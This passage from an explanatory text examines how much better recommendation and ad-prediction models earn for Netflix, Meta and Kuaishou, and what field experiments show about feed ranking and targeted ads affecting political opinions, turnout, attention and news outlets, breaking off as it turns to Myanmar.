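They based the figure on churn, the share of members who leave each month. Churn was in the low single digits, and they credited years of work on personalisation with reducing it by several percentage points. Members who stay keep paying, and Netflix does not have to replace them. The paper does not show the calculation, but the figure is plausible. Netflix had 65 million members, so cutting monthly churn by one percentage point would have kept 650,000 people a month, or 7.8 million a year. The saving would reach $1 billion if each retained member was worth about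 $128.

Personalisation may not have caused the whole fall in churn. During the same years Netflix moved from DVDs to streaming and began releasing its own series, either of which could have led people to stay. In A/B tests that usually ran for two to six months, Netflix did find several changes a year that clearly improved retention. The paper does not add those gains together, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $1 billion they support.

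Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also report that the recommender influenced the choice of about 80 percent of the hours people streamed, with search accounting for the rest. This figure does not measure how much viewing would have fallen without the recommender, because someone who picked a thriller from the homepage might otherwise have searched for it or watched a different one.

### Replacing the recommender in a model

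In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues estimated what would happen if Netflix went back to simpler recommendations. They used the viewing records of about two million American members over 35 days in February and March 2025, when roughly 7,000 titles were available. They first circulated the study in 2025 and revised it in June 2026.

Their model treats each day as a choice between watching one title and watching nothing on Netflix:

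chance of choosing a title = exp(taste + bonus) ÷ [1 + sum over all titles of exp(taste + bonus)]

The taste term multiplies a title's numbers by a person's numbers, as matrix factorisation does, but a small neural network computes the person's numbers from what they have watched. The bonus applies only when Netflix recommends the title and depends on the title's position on the homepage. The 1 stands for watching nothing.

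Netflix recommends titles to people who already like that sort of thing, so it is hard to tell how much of their viewing is due to taste and how much to the recommendation. However, Netflix also adds random variation to its recommendations in order to learn, so people with similar histories sometimes see different titles. The researchers used this variation to separate the two effects. They then checked their model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million members, in which Netflix promoted some kinds of title at the expense of others. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually watched.

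The table shows the estimated effect of replacing the current recommender. Engagement is the chance that a member watches something on a given day. Concentration is the sum of every title's squared share of viewing, so it rises as a few titles take more of the total.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
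| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Showing everyone the same popular titles would keep 88 percent of engagement. Matrix factorisation would recover another 8 points, and all the improvements since then add the last 4. Better recommendations have therefore brought smaller and smaller gains, as they did within the contest. Even random recommendations would keep 84 percent, so the earlier figure of 80 percent of hours does not show how much viewing depends on good recommendations. Members could still search, and the simulations left the row of unfinished shows unchanged, so someone halfway through a series could easily find the next episode.

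These losses are smaller than the gain in Spotify's podcast experiment, which covered only people new to podcasts.

The newer recommender spreads viewing more widely across the catalog. Moderately popular titles gain most from its targeting, because hits appeal to almost everyone and the most obscure titles may suit too few people to target well. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), Guy Aridor, one of the researchers, argues that a large catalog is valuable only if Netflix can match its titles with the right viewers. Some of the recommender's value may therefore come from making Netflix less dependent on a few expensive hits, a benefit the engagement figures do not measure.

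Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and held a stake in the company, and the sixth, Aridor, was a paid contractor. Netflix did not give anyone a random homepage for the study. The researchers checked the model against an experiment that changed recommendations only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, so the 16 percent figure extrapolates well beyond what the experiment tested.

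The 4 percent figure could be too high or too low. The researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, and the system Netflix ran in 2015 was probably better, which would make the past decade's progress worth less than 4 percent. But the bonus reflects members' trust in today's recommendations, so the loss would grow if worse suggestions gradually led people to ignore the homepage. Engagement also counts one episode and five episodes in a day as the same, so the figure is a poor guide to hours watched.

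### Why people watch what Netflix recommends

People who see a title recommended are much more likely to watch it than an average member who does not. Zielnicki and colleagues divide that difference into three parts. Suppose that, among 10,000 average members, 10 would watch a series without a recommendation and 30 with one. Among 10,000 members whom Netflix picks for the series, 160 would watch without a recommendation and 304 with one. These numbers are invented, but they give almost the same shares as the study:

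| Part of the difference | Calculation | Extra viewers | Share in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing taste | 160 − 10 | 150 | 51.3% |
| Targeting | (304 − 160) − (30 − 10) | 124 | 41.9% |
| Mere exposure | 30 − 10 | 20 | 6.8% |

About half of the 294 extra viewers come from Netflix picking people who were already more likely to watch. A firm that credited its recommender with all 294 would make the same mistake as an advertiser who credits an ad with regular customers' purchases. The recommendation itself adds 144 viewers among the people Netflix picked. Only 20 of those reflect the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, and the other 124 come from recommending the series to people who respond more strongly.

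The split between targeting and exposure depends on the model's assumption that recommending a given title in a given position adds the same bonus for everyone. People who like the title more respond more because, at least when probabilities are low, the formula turns the same bonus into a larger increase for those with a higher starting probability. The researchers did not separately measure whether some people are easier to persuade.

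### Whether 4 percent is a lot

A member who watches 4 percent less still pays the same subscription, so Netflix loses subscription income only if some members cancel. A platform that sells ads can earn more from each improvement in prediction without waiting for anyone to renew a subscription.

Small changes in cancellations can still be expensive. If the same share of members leaves every month, the average revenue from a new member is:

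revenue per member = monthly fee ÷ monthly churn

At $15 a month and 2 percent monthly churn, a member brings in $750 on average. If churn rises to 2.1 percent, that falls to about $714, a loss of nearly 5 percent. Reducing churn by even 0.1 percentage points is hard to achieve and hard to detect. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculate that if half the members in an A/B test stay, Netflix needs about two million people in each group to detect a difference of that size.

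The 2026 study does not estimate how many members would cancel if engagement fell by 4 percent. However, Zielnicki and colleagues report that, by Netflix's internal estimates, returning to matrix factorisation now would cost about as much as switching from matrix factorisation to recommending by popularity would have cost in 2015. If that was roughly $1 billion a year, it would equal about 2 percent of Netflix's 2025 revenue of $45.2 billion, or 9 percent of its $11.0 billion profit. That would easily pay for a large team of engineers, but it would be a much smaller share of revenue than in 2015, and Netflix would keep most of its income even with the older algorithm.

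## Why small gains in ad prediction still pay

Netflix has to wait for members to renew before better recommendations pay off, but an advertising platform can earn money from a better prediction the same day. Its advertisers bid again for every ad space and pay when an ad is shown or clicked, or when it leads to a purchase.

Suppose a subscription service has 10 million members who pay $15 a month, and better recommendations lead them to watch 1 percent more. The service still collects $150 million a month. An advertising platform that sells $150 million worth of clicks a month would collect another $1.5 million if better predictions brought 1 percent more clicks at the same price. To collect an extra $1.5 million a month, the subscription service would have to keep 100,000 members who would otherwise have left.

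Meta's main ad-ranking model handles trillions of requests a day, according to Xiong and colleagues. The company's ad revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), and $63.06 billion in the third. A year at that pace would bring in about $245 billion, so a 1 percent gain would be worth:

1% × $245 billion = $2.45 billion a year

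A thousand engineers who cost $1 million each would use up less than half of that.

### How the platform and advertisers share the gain

A 1 percent rise in clicks does not always raise revenue by 1 percent. In the earlier auction example, advertiser B got 30 clicks per thousand showings and paid $20, the amount that A's losing ad was worth. Suppose a better model finds people who are 10 percent more likely to click on B's ad. B now gets 33 clicks but still pays $20, because A's ad is worth no more than before. If these people are also 10 percent more likely to click on A's ad, that ad becomes worth $22, and B has to pay $22 to win, which raises the platform's revenue by 10 percent.

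How much the platform earns from a better model also depends on how advertisers set their budgets. Suppose a shop gets 25 purchases a day for $1,000, and a better model raises that to 26. If the shop has a fixed budget of $1,000, it gets the extra purchase for free, but if it has asked for as many purchases as possible at $40 each, it pays $1,040. A shop with a fixed budget may raise it after noticing that its ads work better, so the platform's revenue can rise some time after the model improves.

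### How Meta measures small improvements

The formula for normalized entropy, the error measure that Meta's engineers use to compare ad models, is:

normalized entropy = average log loss ÷ −[p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of showings that led to a click or a conversion. A score of 1 means the model does no better than always guessing the average, and a perfect model scores 0. If 3 percent of showings lead to a click, the divisor is about 0.135. A model with an average log loss of 0.108 would then score 0.80, and a 0.25 percent improvement would lower its score to 0.798.

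No real model can get its prediction error close to zero. Even a model that had each person's exact chance of clicking could not predict which three people in a hundred would click today. A cut that is a small share of the total error can therefore be a much larger share of the error that a better model could remove. It can also change which ad wins, as in the earlier auction example.

### What larger ad models have gained

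Three studies from 2026 report live tests of larger ad models, each against a different baseline.

| Change | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaTTE user model | Meta's existing ad-ranking system | 4.3% more conversions on Facebook Feed and Reels |
| Kuaishou's GR4AD, 0.03 billion parameters | Kuaishou's older ad system | 2.13% more revenue |
| Kuaishou's GR4AD, 0.32 billion parameters | Kuaishou's older ad system | 4.43% more revenue |
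| 34 updates to Meta's ad models | The earlier version of each model | 0.36% on Meta's main business metrics |

LLaTTE is the large model that summarises a person's history before an ad space comes up. It cut normalized entropy by about 0.25 percent in Meta's most important ad ranker. Xiong and colleagues also trained versions of different sizes and found that the error fell along a predictable curve:

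change in normalized entropy = −α × log₁₀(computing) + constant

Each tenfold increase in computing cut the user model's error by about 0.1 percent, whether the engineers added layers, widened them or gave the model a longer history. That would cut the error in the final ranking by about 0.05 percent. The gain also depended on the data. Going from one layer to four cut the user model's error by 0.07 percent when it had only the ads' ID numbers, and by 0.12 percent when it also had descriptions of their content.

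GR4AD is Kuaishou's generative ad model, which Xue and colleagues tested at four sizes. The largest had nearly eleven times as many parameters as the smallest and earned about 2.3 percent more (1.0443 ÷ 1.0213). Even the smallest beat the older system by 2.13 percent, so a large part of the gain came from the new design rather than from size. The full GR4AD system beat the older system by 4.28 percent, but its gain was only about 2.6 percent over OneRec-V2, another generative model that had already beaten the older system by 1.68 percent.

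The 34 updates come from *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (Landy, Tiao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that trains about 20 versions of a model and uses the results to choose how large to make each part. Meta gave each updated model between 1.2 and 10 times its predecessor's computing budget, so the gains reflect the extra computing as well as the tool. On recorded data, normalized entropy improved by an average of 0.66 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.59 percentage points.

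The live gain of 0.36 percent is a total that Meta did not measure as a single effect. The first 11 updates added 0.07 percent and the next 23 added 0.29 percent. The two groups had almost identical average improvements on recorded data, at 0.66 and 0.67 percent, yet the later updates each added about twice as much live gain on average. Accuracy on recorded data is therefore a rough guide to what an update will earn.

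A 0.1 percent cut in a recommender's loss typically raises a platform's main metrics by more than 0.5 percent, according to a rule of thumb in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026). At 0.5 percent for each 0.1 percent cut, LLaTTE's 0.25 percent cut would have raised those metrics by 1.25 percent. It raised conversions by 4.3 percent, though revenue may not have risen by the same amount.

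### Why 4.3 percent more conversions is not 4.3 percent more revenue

Xiong and colleagues value LLaTTE's 4.3 percent improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even $900 million would be less than 0.4 percent of Meta's ad revenue at its 2026 pace. Facebook Feed and Reels supply only part of that revenue, but this doesn't explain the whole difference between the two percentages. If they supplied a third, or about $80 billion, 4.3 percent of that would still be $3.4 billion.

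Kuaishou saw a similar gap when GR4AD raised the conversion rate by about 10 percent but revenue by about 4 percent. Given the auction arithmetic, advertisers probably kept much of the gain as cheaper conversions. They may later have spent some of the savings on more ads, which a short test would miss.

Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in July 2026 that improvements to the company's ad models had brought 8.3 percent more ad clicks and 15.7 percent more conversions on Facebook. Hutchinson reported in October that Meta had repeated the figures and dated the gains to the second quarter. Together, the figures imply that each click was nearly 7 percent more likely to lead to a conversion (1.157 ÷ 1.083). A year earlier, Meta had credited its GEM model with 5 percent more conversions on Instagram and 3 percent more on Facebook Feed. All of these figures come from Meta, which sells the ads,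 and none of them measures revenue.

Many of the extra conversions might also have happened without the ads. In the randomised tests of Facebook ads, the median campaign raised purchases and other final steps by 5 percent, so ads would have caused only about 48 of every 1,000 purchases by people who saw them. A 15.7 percent rise would add 157 purchases to each 1,000. If ads caused the same share of these as before, they would be responsible for only seven or eight. If they caused all 157, the number of sales due to ads would have more than quadrupled. The true number of extra sales due to ads could be anywhere in this range, or even lower if the new models mainly became better at finding people who were about to buy.

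Some extra sales are also taken from other shops. If a better-chosen ad leads a man to buy running shoes from one shop instead of another, the advertiser gains a customer but total shoe sales do not rise. The platform can still profit, because the shop that lost the sale may bid more for ads next time to win customers back.

Even a randomised test can overstate the gain when the old and new models draw on the same advertising budgets. If the new model finds buyers faster, it may spend money that the old model would have used later in the day, and so look better partly because the old model has less to spend. Meta's experiment on outside data avoided this by giving each group its own share of the budget.

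### What rising ad prices show

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta showed 10 percent more ads than a year earlier and charged 14 percent more for each, according to EconoTimes. Together, these increases amount to growth of about 25 percent, close to the 26 percent rise in ad revenue. Better targeting could explain part of the price increase.

Prices also depend on how much advertisers want to spend and how many ad spaces Meta offers. Li attributed the 12 percent price rise in the second quarter to better ad performance, a stronger economy than a year before and favourable exchange rates. She did not say how much each contributed. She added that growth in regions and parts of the apps where ads are cheaper had held the average price down.

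Revenue can grow at much the same rate even when the mix of price and volume changes a great deal. Meta reported that in the fourth quarter of 2025 the number of ads shown rose by 18 percent and prices rose by 6 percent, which also works out to revenue growth of about 25 percent. Prices rose more than twice as fast in the later quarter, but that doesn't mean ad prediction improved more than twice as fast.

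Machine learning also contributed to the growth in the number of ads shown. Meta credits better recommendations for much of a double-digit rise in time spent on Instagram in the second quarter, and more time leaves room for more ads. But Meta also gained users, adjusted how many ads it showed and finished introducing ads on Threads, its rival to X.

### When more computing stops paying

LLaTTE probably earns many times what it costs. If renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost $3 an hour, a gain of $300 million a year would pay for more than 11,000 running constantly.

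Kuaishou gave up a little revenue to save computing power. One change to GR4AD lowered its revenue gain from 4.32 to 4.28 percent but let the same hardware handle about 80 percent more requests. The company runs the 0.16-billion-parameter version across its ad system, although a version twice as large earned more in tests. When traffic is light, it uses the spare capacity to consider more candidate ads. Meta's ranking system similarly matches model size to each request.

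Such savings matter because the returns diminish. If each tenfold increase in computing adds about 2 percent to revenue, the cost soon grows faster than the gain. Suppose the first increase costs $1 million a year in research and training, the second $10 million, the third $100 million and the fourth $1 billion. A platform with $1 billion in revenue gains about $20 million each time, so it should stop after the second. Meta would gain nearly $5 billion each time and could afford all four. This advantage of size applies to research and training, which cost about the same however many people use the model, while the cost of running the model grows with the number of requests. Better designs can also make further increases in computing worthwhile. Meta reported in 2025 that a new design for GEM had doubled the benefit of adding a given amount of data and computing.

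Meta's accounts do not show how close it is to that point. By Meta's figures, its costs in the third quarter of 2026 were $20.9 billion higher than a year earlier. Ad revenue rose by only $13 billion, from the $50.08 billion reported in PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025), so the operating margin fell from 40 to 20 percent. But the fall in profit is poor evidence that ad prediction has stopped paying, because the costs included large legal settlements, as Gerut reports, and much of Meta's computing goes to training general AI models.

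More accurate predictions bring in a lot of money when a firm can charge for each extra response, makes an enormous number of predictions and already has an audience. Netflix has the audience but does not charge subscribers for each extra hour of viewing. A start-up with $10 million a year in ad revenue can charge for every extra click and could copy much of the design that Xiong and colleagues published. But a 1 percent gain in revenue would bring it $100,000 a year, which might not cover one engineer's salary.

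## How feed ranking and targeted ads affect politics

A 1 percent gain in ad revenue is worth more than $1 billion a year to Meta, while a 1 percent shift in votes changes the result only in close elections. In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each, and without them he would have tied Donald Trump in the Electoral College.

Feeds and ads could influence politics by four routes:

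- They could change people's opinions or votes.
- They could change how many people vote, and which ones.
- They could change what people see and talk about.
- They could change how politicians and news outlets behave, if these adapt to whatever the ranking rewards.

Researchers can study how feeds affect people's opinions, turnout and attention by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users. The evidence about effects on politicians and news outlets is much weaker because similar experiments on them are hard to run.

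### Five experiments during the 2020 election

Around the 2020 presidential election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on consenting American users. Meta's researchers took part, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

| Change | Participants | Length | Main effect on use or knowledge | Effect on political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
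| Newest posts first, instead of the algorithm | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | Much less time in the apps | None detected |
| Most reshared posts removed | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | Less political news seen, lower news knowledge | None detected |
| A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | Less uncivil language seen | None detected |
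| Account deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Less political activity online | None detected |
| Political ads removed | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | No clear change | None detected |

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues found that people with a chronological Facebook feed saw fewer uncivil posts, but more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Removing reshares reduced the political news people saw and their knowledge of current events, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*.

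*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) addressed the fear of echo chambers, in which people hear only from their own side. The median user got about half of their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of it that way. When the experiment cut the average like-minded share from 54 to 36 percent, people reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw, and their opinions did not measurably change.

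For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid a randomly chosen 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off one of the two apps for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. People who left Facebook for six weeks posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions than those who left for one week. They also did worse on questions about recent news, but may have been better at spotting false stories.

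Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Trump. On a scale that counts a Trump vote as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0, the average fell by 0.026, equivalent to 13 of every 1,000 participants switching from Trump to Biden. This result narrowly missed the stricter threshold the researchers had set to guard against chance findings, because they were testing many outcomes. They estimated that Trump's share of the two-party vote fell by 1.16 percentage points, enough to decide a close state if the effect was real and applied to all voters. Even then, it could not be attributed to the ranking, because leaving Facebook also removed friends' posts, groups and ads.

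### The dispute over emergency measures

Meta changed its algorithm while these experiments were running. Around the election, it switched on emergency measures, known internally as "break glass", to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues calculated that untrustworthy sources' share of the news people saw on Facebook fell by roughly a quarter while the measures were in force.

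The control groups used the algorithm while unusually cautious measures were in place. This matters most for the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did, because the comparison might have come out differently a few months earlier. It also weakens the null results on opinion. Guess and colleagues stood by their findings, which are still sound as a description of those three months. Nobody can rerun the election without the measures to find out how much difference they made.

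### Reranking people's feeds without the platform's help

Later experiments used browser extensions, similar to the one that rearranged Google's results, so they didn't have to rely on the platforms. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment that reranked the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week in summer 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed.

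One group saw 91 percent fewer of these posts than its control group and rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100. Another group saw 23 percent more and rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder. The two effects were about the same size, even though the first change in exposure was about four times as large. The margins of error are wide enough to explain this, since either effect could have been close to zero or over 4 degrees. People also reported less anger and sadness while reading the milder feed, but the difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

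Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. For up to six months around the 2024 election, participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Some promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable outlets. Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. Support for political violence, empathy for the other side and news knowledge did not change. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used the phone apps still saw their normal feeds there.

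These estimates are close to those from the 2020 experiments, although the results seem to contradict each other. The five alternative feeds reduced affective polarization, people's preference for their own party over the other, by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. Deactivating Facebook in 2020 reduced it by 0.031, which was not statistically significant. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more, about four times as large as either. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so each effect equals a little over a year of that growth.

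### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Both of those extensions tested rankings that researchers had invented, whereas Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24 percent had chosen the chronological feed.

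| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

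All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues, but they did not change party or come to dislike the other party more. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

The researchers attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts and reads their posts in chronological order. She switches to the algorithm, which also shows her posts by strangers, and she follows ten of them. When she switches back, she still sees posts from those ten. Someone who has used the algorithm for years already follows accounts found this way, so turning it off removes only part of its influence.

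The feeds support this. Gauthier and colleagues looked at the chronological feeds that participants would have seen at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. People can also keep an opinion after they stop seeing the posts that formed it, regardless of which accounts they follow.

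Another possible explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but it could not account for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control what one reads.

If the main explanation is right, the chronological-feed test at Meta could not have detected all of the algorithm's effects. In the test, three months off the algorithm did not change long-standing users' opinions, but those users might have held different opinions if they had never used it. The X result may not carry over to Facebook, however, because nearly half the posts in the chronological feeds on X were political, while political posts made up only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020.

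### Targeted political ads

Political ads on Facebook and Instagram mostly reached people who already agreed with them. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) found that the average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week. Campaigns targeted 62 percent of these ads using data they supplied, such as lists of supporters. Of the presidential ads, 46 percent were requests for donations and 26 percent were attempts to persuade. Campaigns that want donations have reason to target loyal supporters, who are more likely to give.

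Removing all political ads for the last six weeks of the campaign had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, donations, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The researchers could rule out an effect on turnout larger than about 0.7 percentage points. (The article prints this as 0.0069 percentage points, but it codes turnout as 0 or 1, so 0.0069 means 0.69 points.) They could also rule out a change in vote choice equivalent to more than 2.7 percentage points in the margin between the candidates. That is precise for an experiment of this kind, but Georgia's margin was about a tenth as large.

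The ads may still have been worth buying. According to a Cato Institute research brief on the study, $1,000 of the online ads could have gained at most 8.7 votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 votes for television. The online ads may also have gained no votes.

The experiment tested the ads that campaigns chose to run, and those ads may not have made the best use of targeting. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested how much a campaign could gain by matching messages to voters. They tried out many ads in surveys, then used machine learning to choose an ad for each person. When all the ads were about the same policy, the matched ads were on average at least 70 percent more persuasive than the alternatives, which included showing everyone the single best ad. If the single best ad moved opinion by 3 points on a 100-point scale, ads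 that were 70 percent more persuasive would move it by about 5 points.

Most of that advantage came from one of the two policies in the study. Targeting people by more than one characteristic, such as age as well as party, brought no further gain. A campaign could therefore get most of the benefit from one fact in a voter file, without a detailed psychological profile. Participants saw the ads in a survey, where they could not scroll past them.

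### What Cambridge Analytica could do

Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy behind the privacy case in New Mexico, promoted its use of such profiles to attract clients. The academic Aleksandr Kogan had built a personality quiz that collected data on the people who took it and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. The company used the data to estimate personality traits and worked on Trump's 2016 campaign. After the story broke in 2018, many people concluded that the company had found a way to manipulate voters individually.

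After seizing Cambridge Analytica's servers, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used common methods and widely available software. The company's claim to hold 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans seemed exaggerated, and some of its own staff had doubted the accuracy of its predictions. The regulator found no sign that the company had taken part in the Brexit referendum, apart from some early work for the UK Independence Party. Brad Parscale, who ran the Trump campaign's digital operation, said the campaign had not used the company's personality profiles.

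The limits of the method make this plausible. Even the model that judged personality better than people's friends explained less than a third of the variation in personality test scores. A campaign would still have needed to turn a rough personality score into a more persuasive ad. The company misused a great deal of private data, but nobody has produced good evidence that its profiles changed many votes.

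### Getting people to the polls

A simple reminder on Facebook measurably affected voter turnout. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues showed about 60 million American users a message with an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had clicked it. Small control groups saw either no message or the same message without the pictures of friends. The researchers matched about 6 million users to public voting records and published the results in 2012.

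*Social influence and political mobilization*, the follow-up study, restates the estimates that the message directly led about 60,000 people to vote and another 280,000 through its effect on their close friends. Together that is about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population. The version that didn't show friends had no measurable effect on voting. The follow-up repeated the test in the 2012 presidential election and again found a small increase.

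This influence came from Facebook's size and its network of friends. The software did not need to predict anything about a user to show everyone the same message. A platform that wanted to help one party could use predictions to show the reminder only to that party's likely supporters, but the experiment did not do this.

Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million social media advertising campaign against Trump that tried to influence who voted in 2020. The campaign ran for eight months and covered 2 million voters in five closely contested states. It had no detectable effect on average turnout. Turnout rose by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by an estimated 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

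Among a million such voters split evenly between the candidates, those estimates would mean 2,000 more votes from Biden's side and 1,500 fewer from Trump's. Biden won Georgia by almost 12,000 votes. So an ad campaign like this could decide only an extremely close contest, and the other side can run one too.

### What people see and talk about

Ranking affects what people see much more than what they believe. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, news organisations supplied 27 percent of the posts in X's chronological feed and 11 percent in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 22 to 27 percent. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, a tilt that other researchers had found before Elon Musk bought the company.

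Twitter's algorithm also favoured angry political posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users rated all the posts without knowing which list each came from. Political posts chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the other list, by 0.75 standard deviations. They were also more hostile to the other political side and left readers feeling slightly worse about it.

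Readers rated the posts chosen by the engagement algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list, but they rated its political posts lower. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced anger in the feed, mostly by removing posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking for engagement is therefore not the only source of the problem, because people also say they want some divisive posts.

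X's algorithm showed people slightly more political content than a chronological feed would have, while Facebook's showed them less. Both algorithms predict engagement, so the difference probably depends on what each company chooses to reward, what people post on each platform and whom they follow.

A platform can make its feed calmer without losing its audience. Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences. In another experiment, Northwestern University researchers (2026) reduced the influence of people who post constantly and found that users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

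What people see also affects what they know. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French presidential election, found that participants who left Facebook knew less about the news, as did Americans who left it in 2020. A platform can therefore influence which events people have heard of without changing their opinions of them. The power of these systems over behaviour is easiest to demonstrate through what people know, because the platform directly controls what they see on the screen.

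### How politicians and news outlets adapt

The like-minded-sources experiment included 23,377 people, about one in 10,000 of Facebook's monthly users in the United States, which was too few to give politicians a reason to change what they posted. When a platform changes its ranking for everyone, politicians have reason to post differently, and their new behaviour can affect even voters who have never opened the app. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds does not measure this effect.

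In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to give much more weight to comments and reshares. A post attacking an opponent could then outrank a popular but uncontroversial one if it started an argument. Political parties in several European countries complained about the change, according to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80 percent after the change, and it said the algorithm was the reason.

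The parties' statements are direct testimony about their motives, which experiments on users cannot provide. But parties may prefer to blame Facebook for attacks they wanted to make anyway, and Polish politics was becoming more hostile for other reasons. Nobody has a comparison group of similar parties whose voters kept the old ranking.

News outlets and politicians have a well-documented incentive to post about their opponents. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. People shared posts about the opposing side about twice as often as posts about their own. Some of that difference reflects tastes readers had before ranking algorithms existed. A ranking system that rewards sharing then shows such posts to more people, and politicians can see the engagement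 figures.

News outlets depend on feed ranking for attention and visitors. In October 2017 Facebook tested a separate feed for publishers' posts in Slovakia and five other countries. Slovak journalist Filip Struhárik found that Slovakia's 60 largest media pages soon got only about a quarter of their usual likes, comments and shares. LittleThings, an American website that published cheerful stories, closed in February 2018 and said Facebook's new ranking had cut its traffic from unpaid posts by 75 percent.

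An outlet that relies on a feed for its readers has to write what the algorithm ranks highly, find readers elsewhere or close. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned Facebook in 2018 that its new ranking rewarded divisive articles and put pressure on his staff to produce more of them. That pressure may have eased as Facebook has sent publishers fewer readers. The Reuters Institute reported in 2025 that traffic from Facebook to news sites had fallen by two thirds in two years.

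These effects could be larger than any measured effect on individual opinion. If the parties' account is right, one ranking change altered the tone of campaigns in several countries for everyone who followed them. Such broad effects are hard to measure because there is no unaffected group of voters to compare against.

### Violence in Myanmar

The most serious accusation against feed ranking concerns Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and over 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most of its users regarded it as the internet. A review that Facebook commissioned concluded the same year that the company had not done enough to prevent such use, and Facebook agreed.

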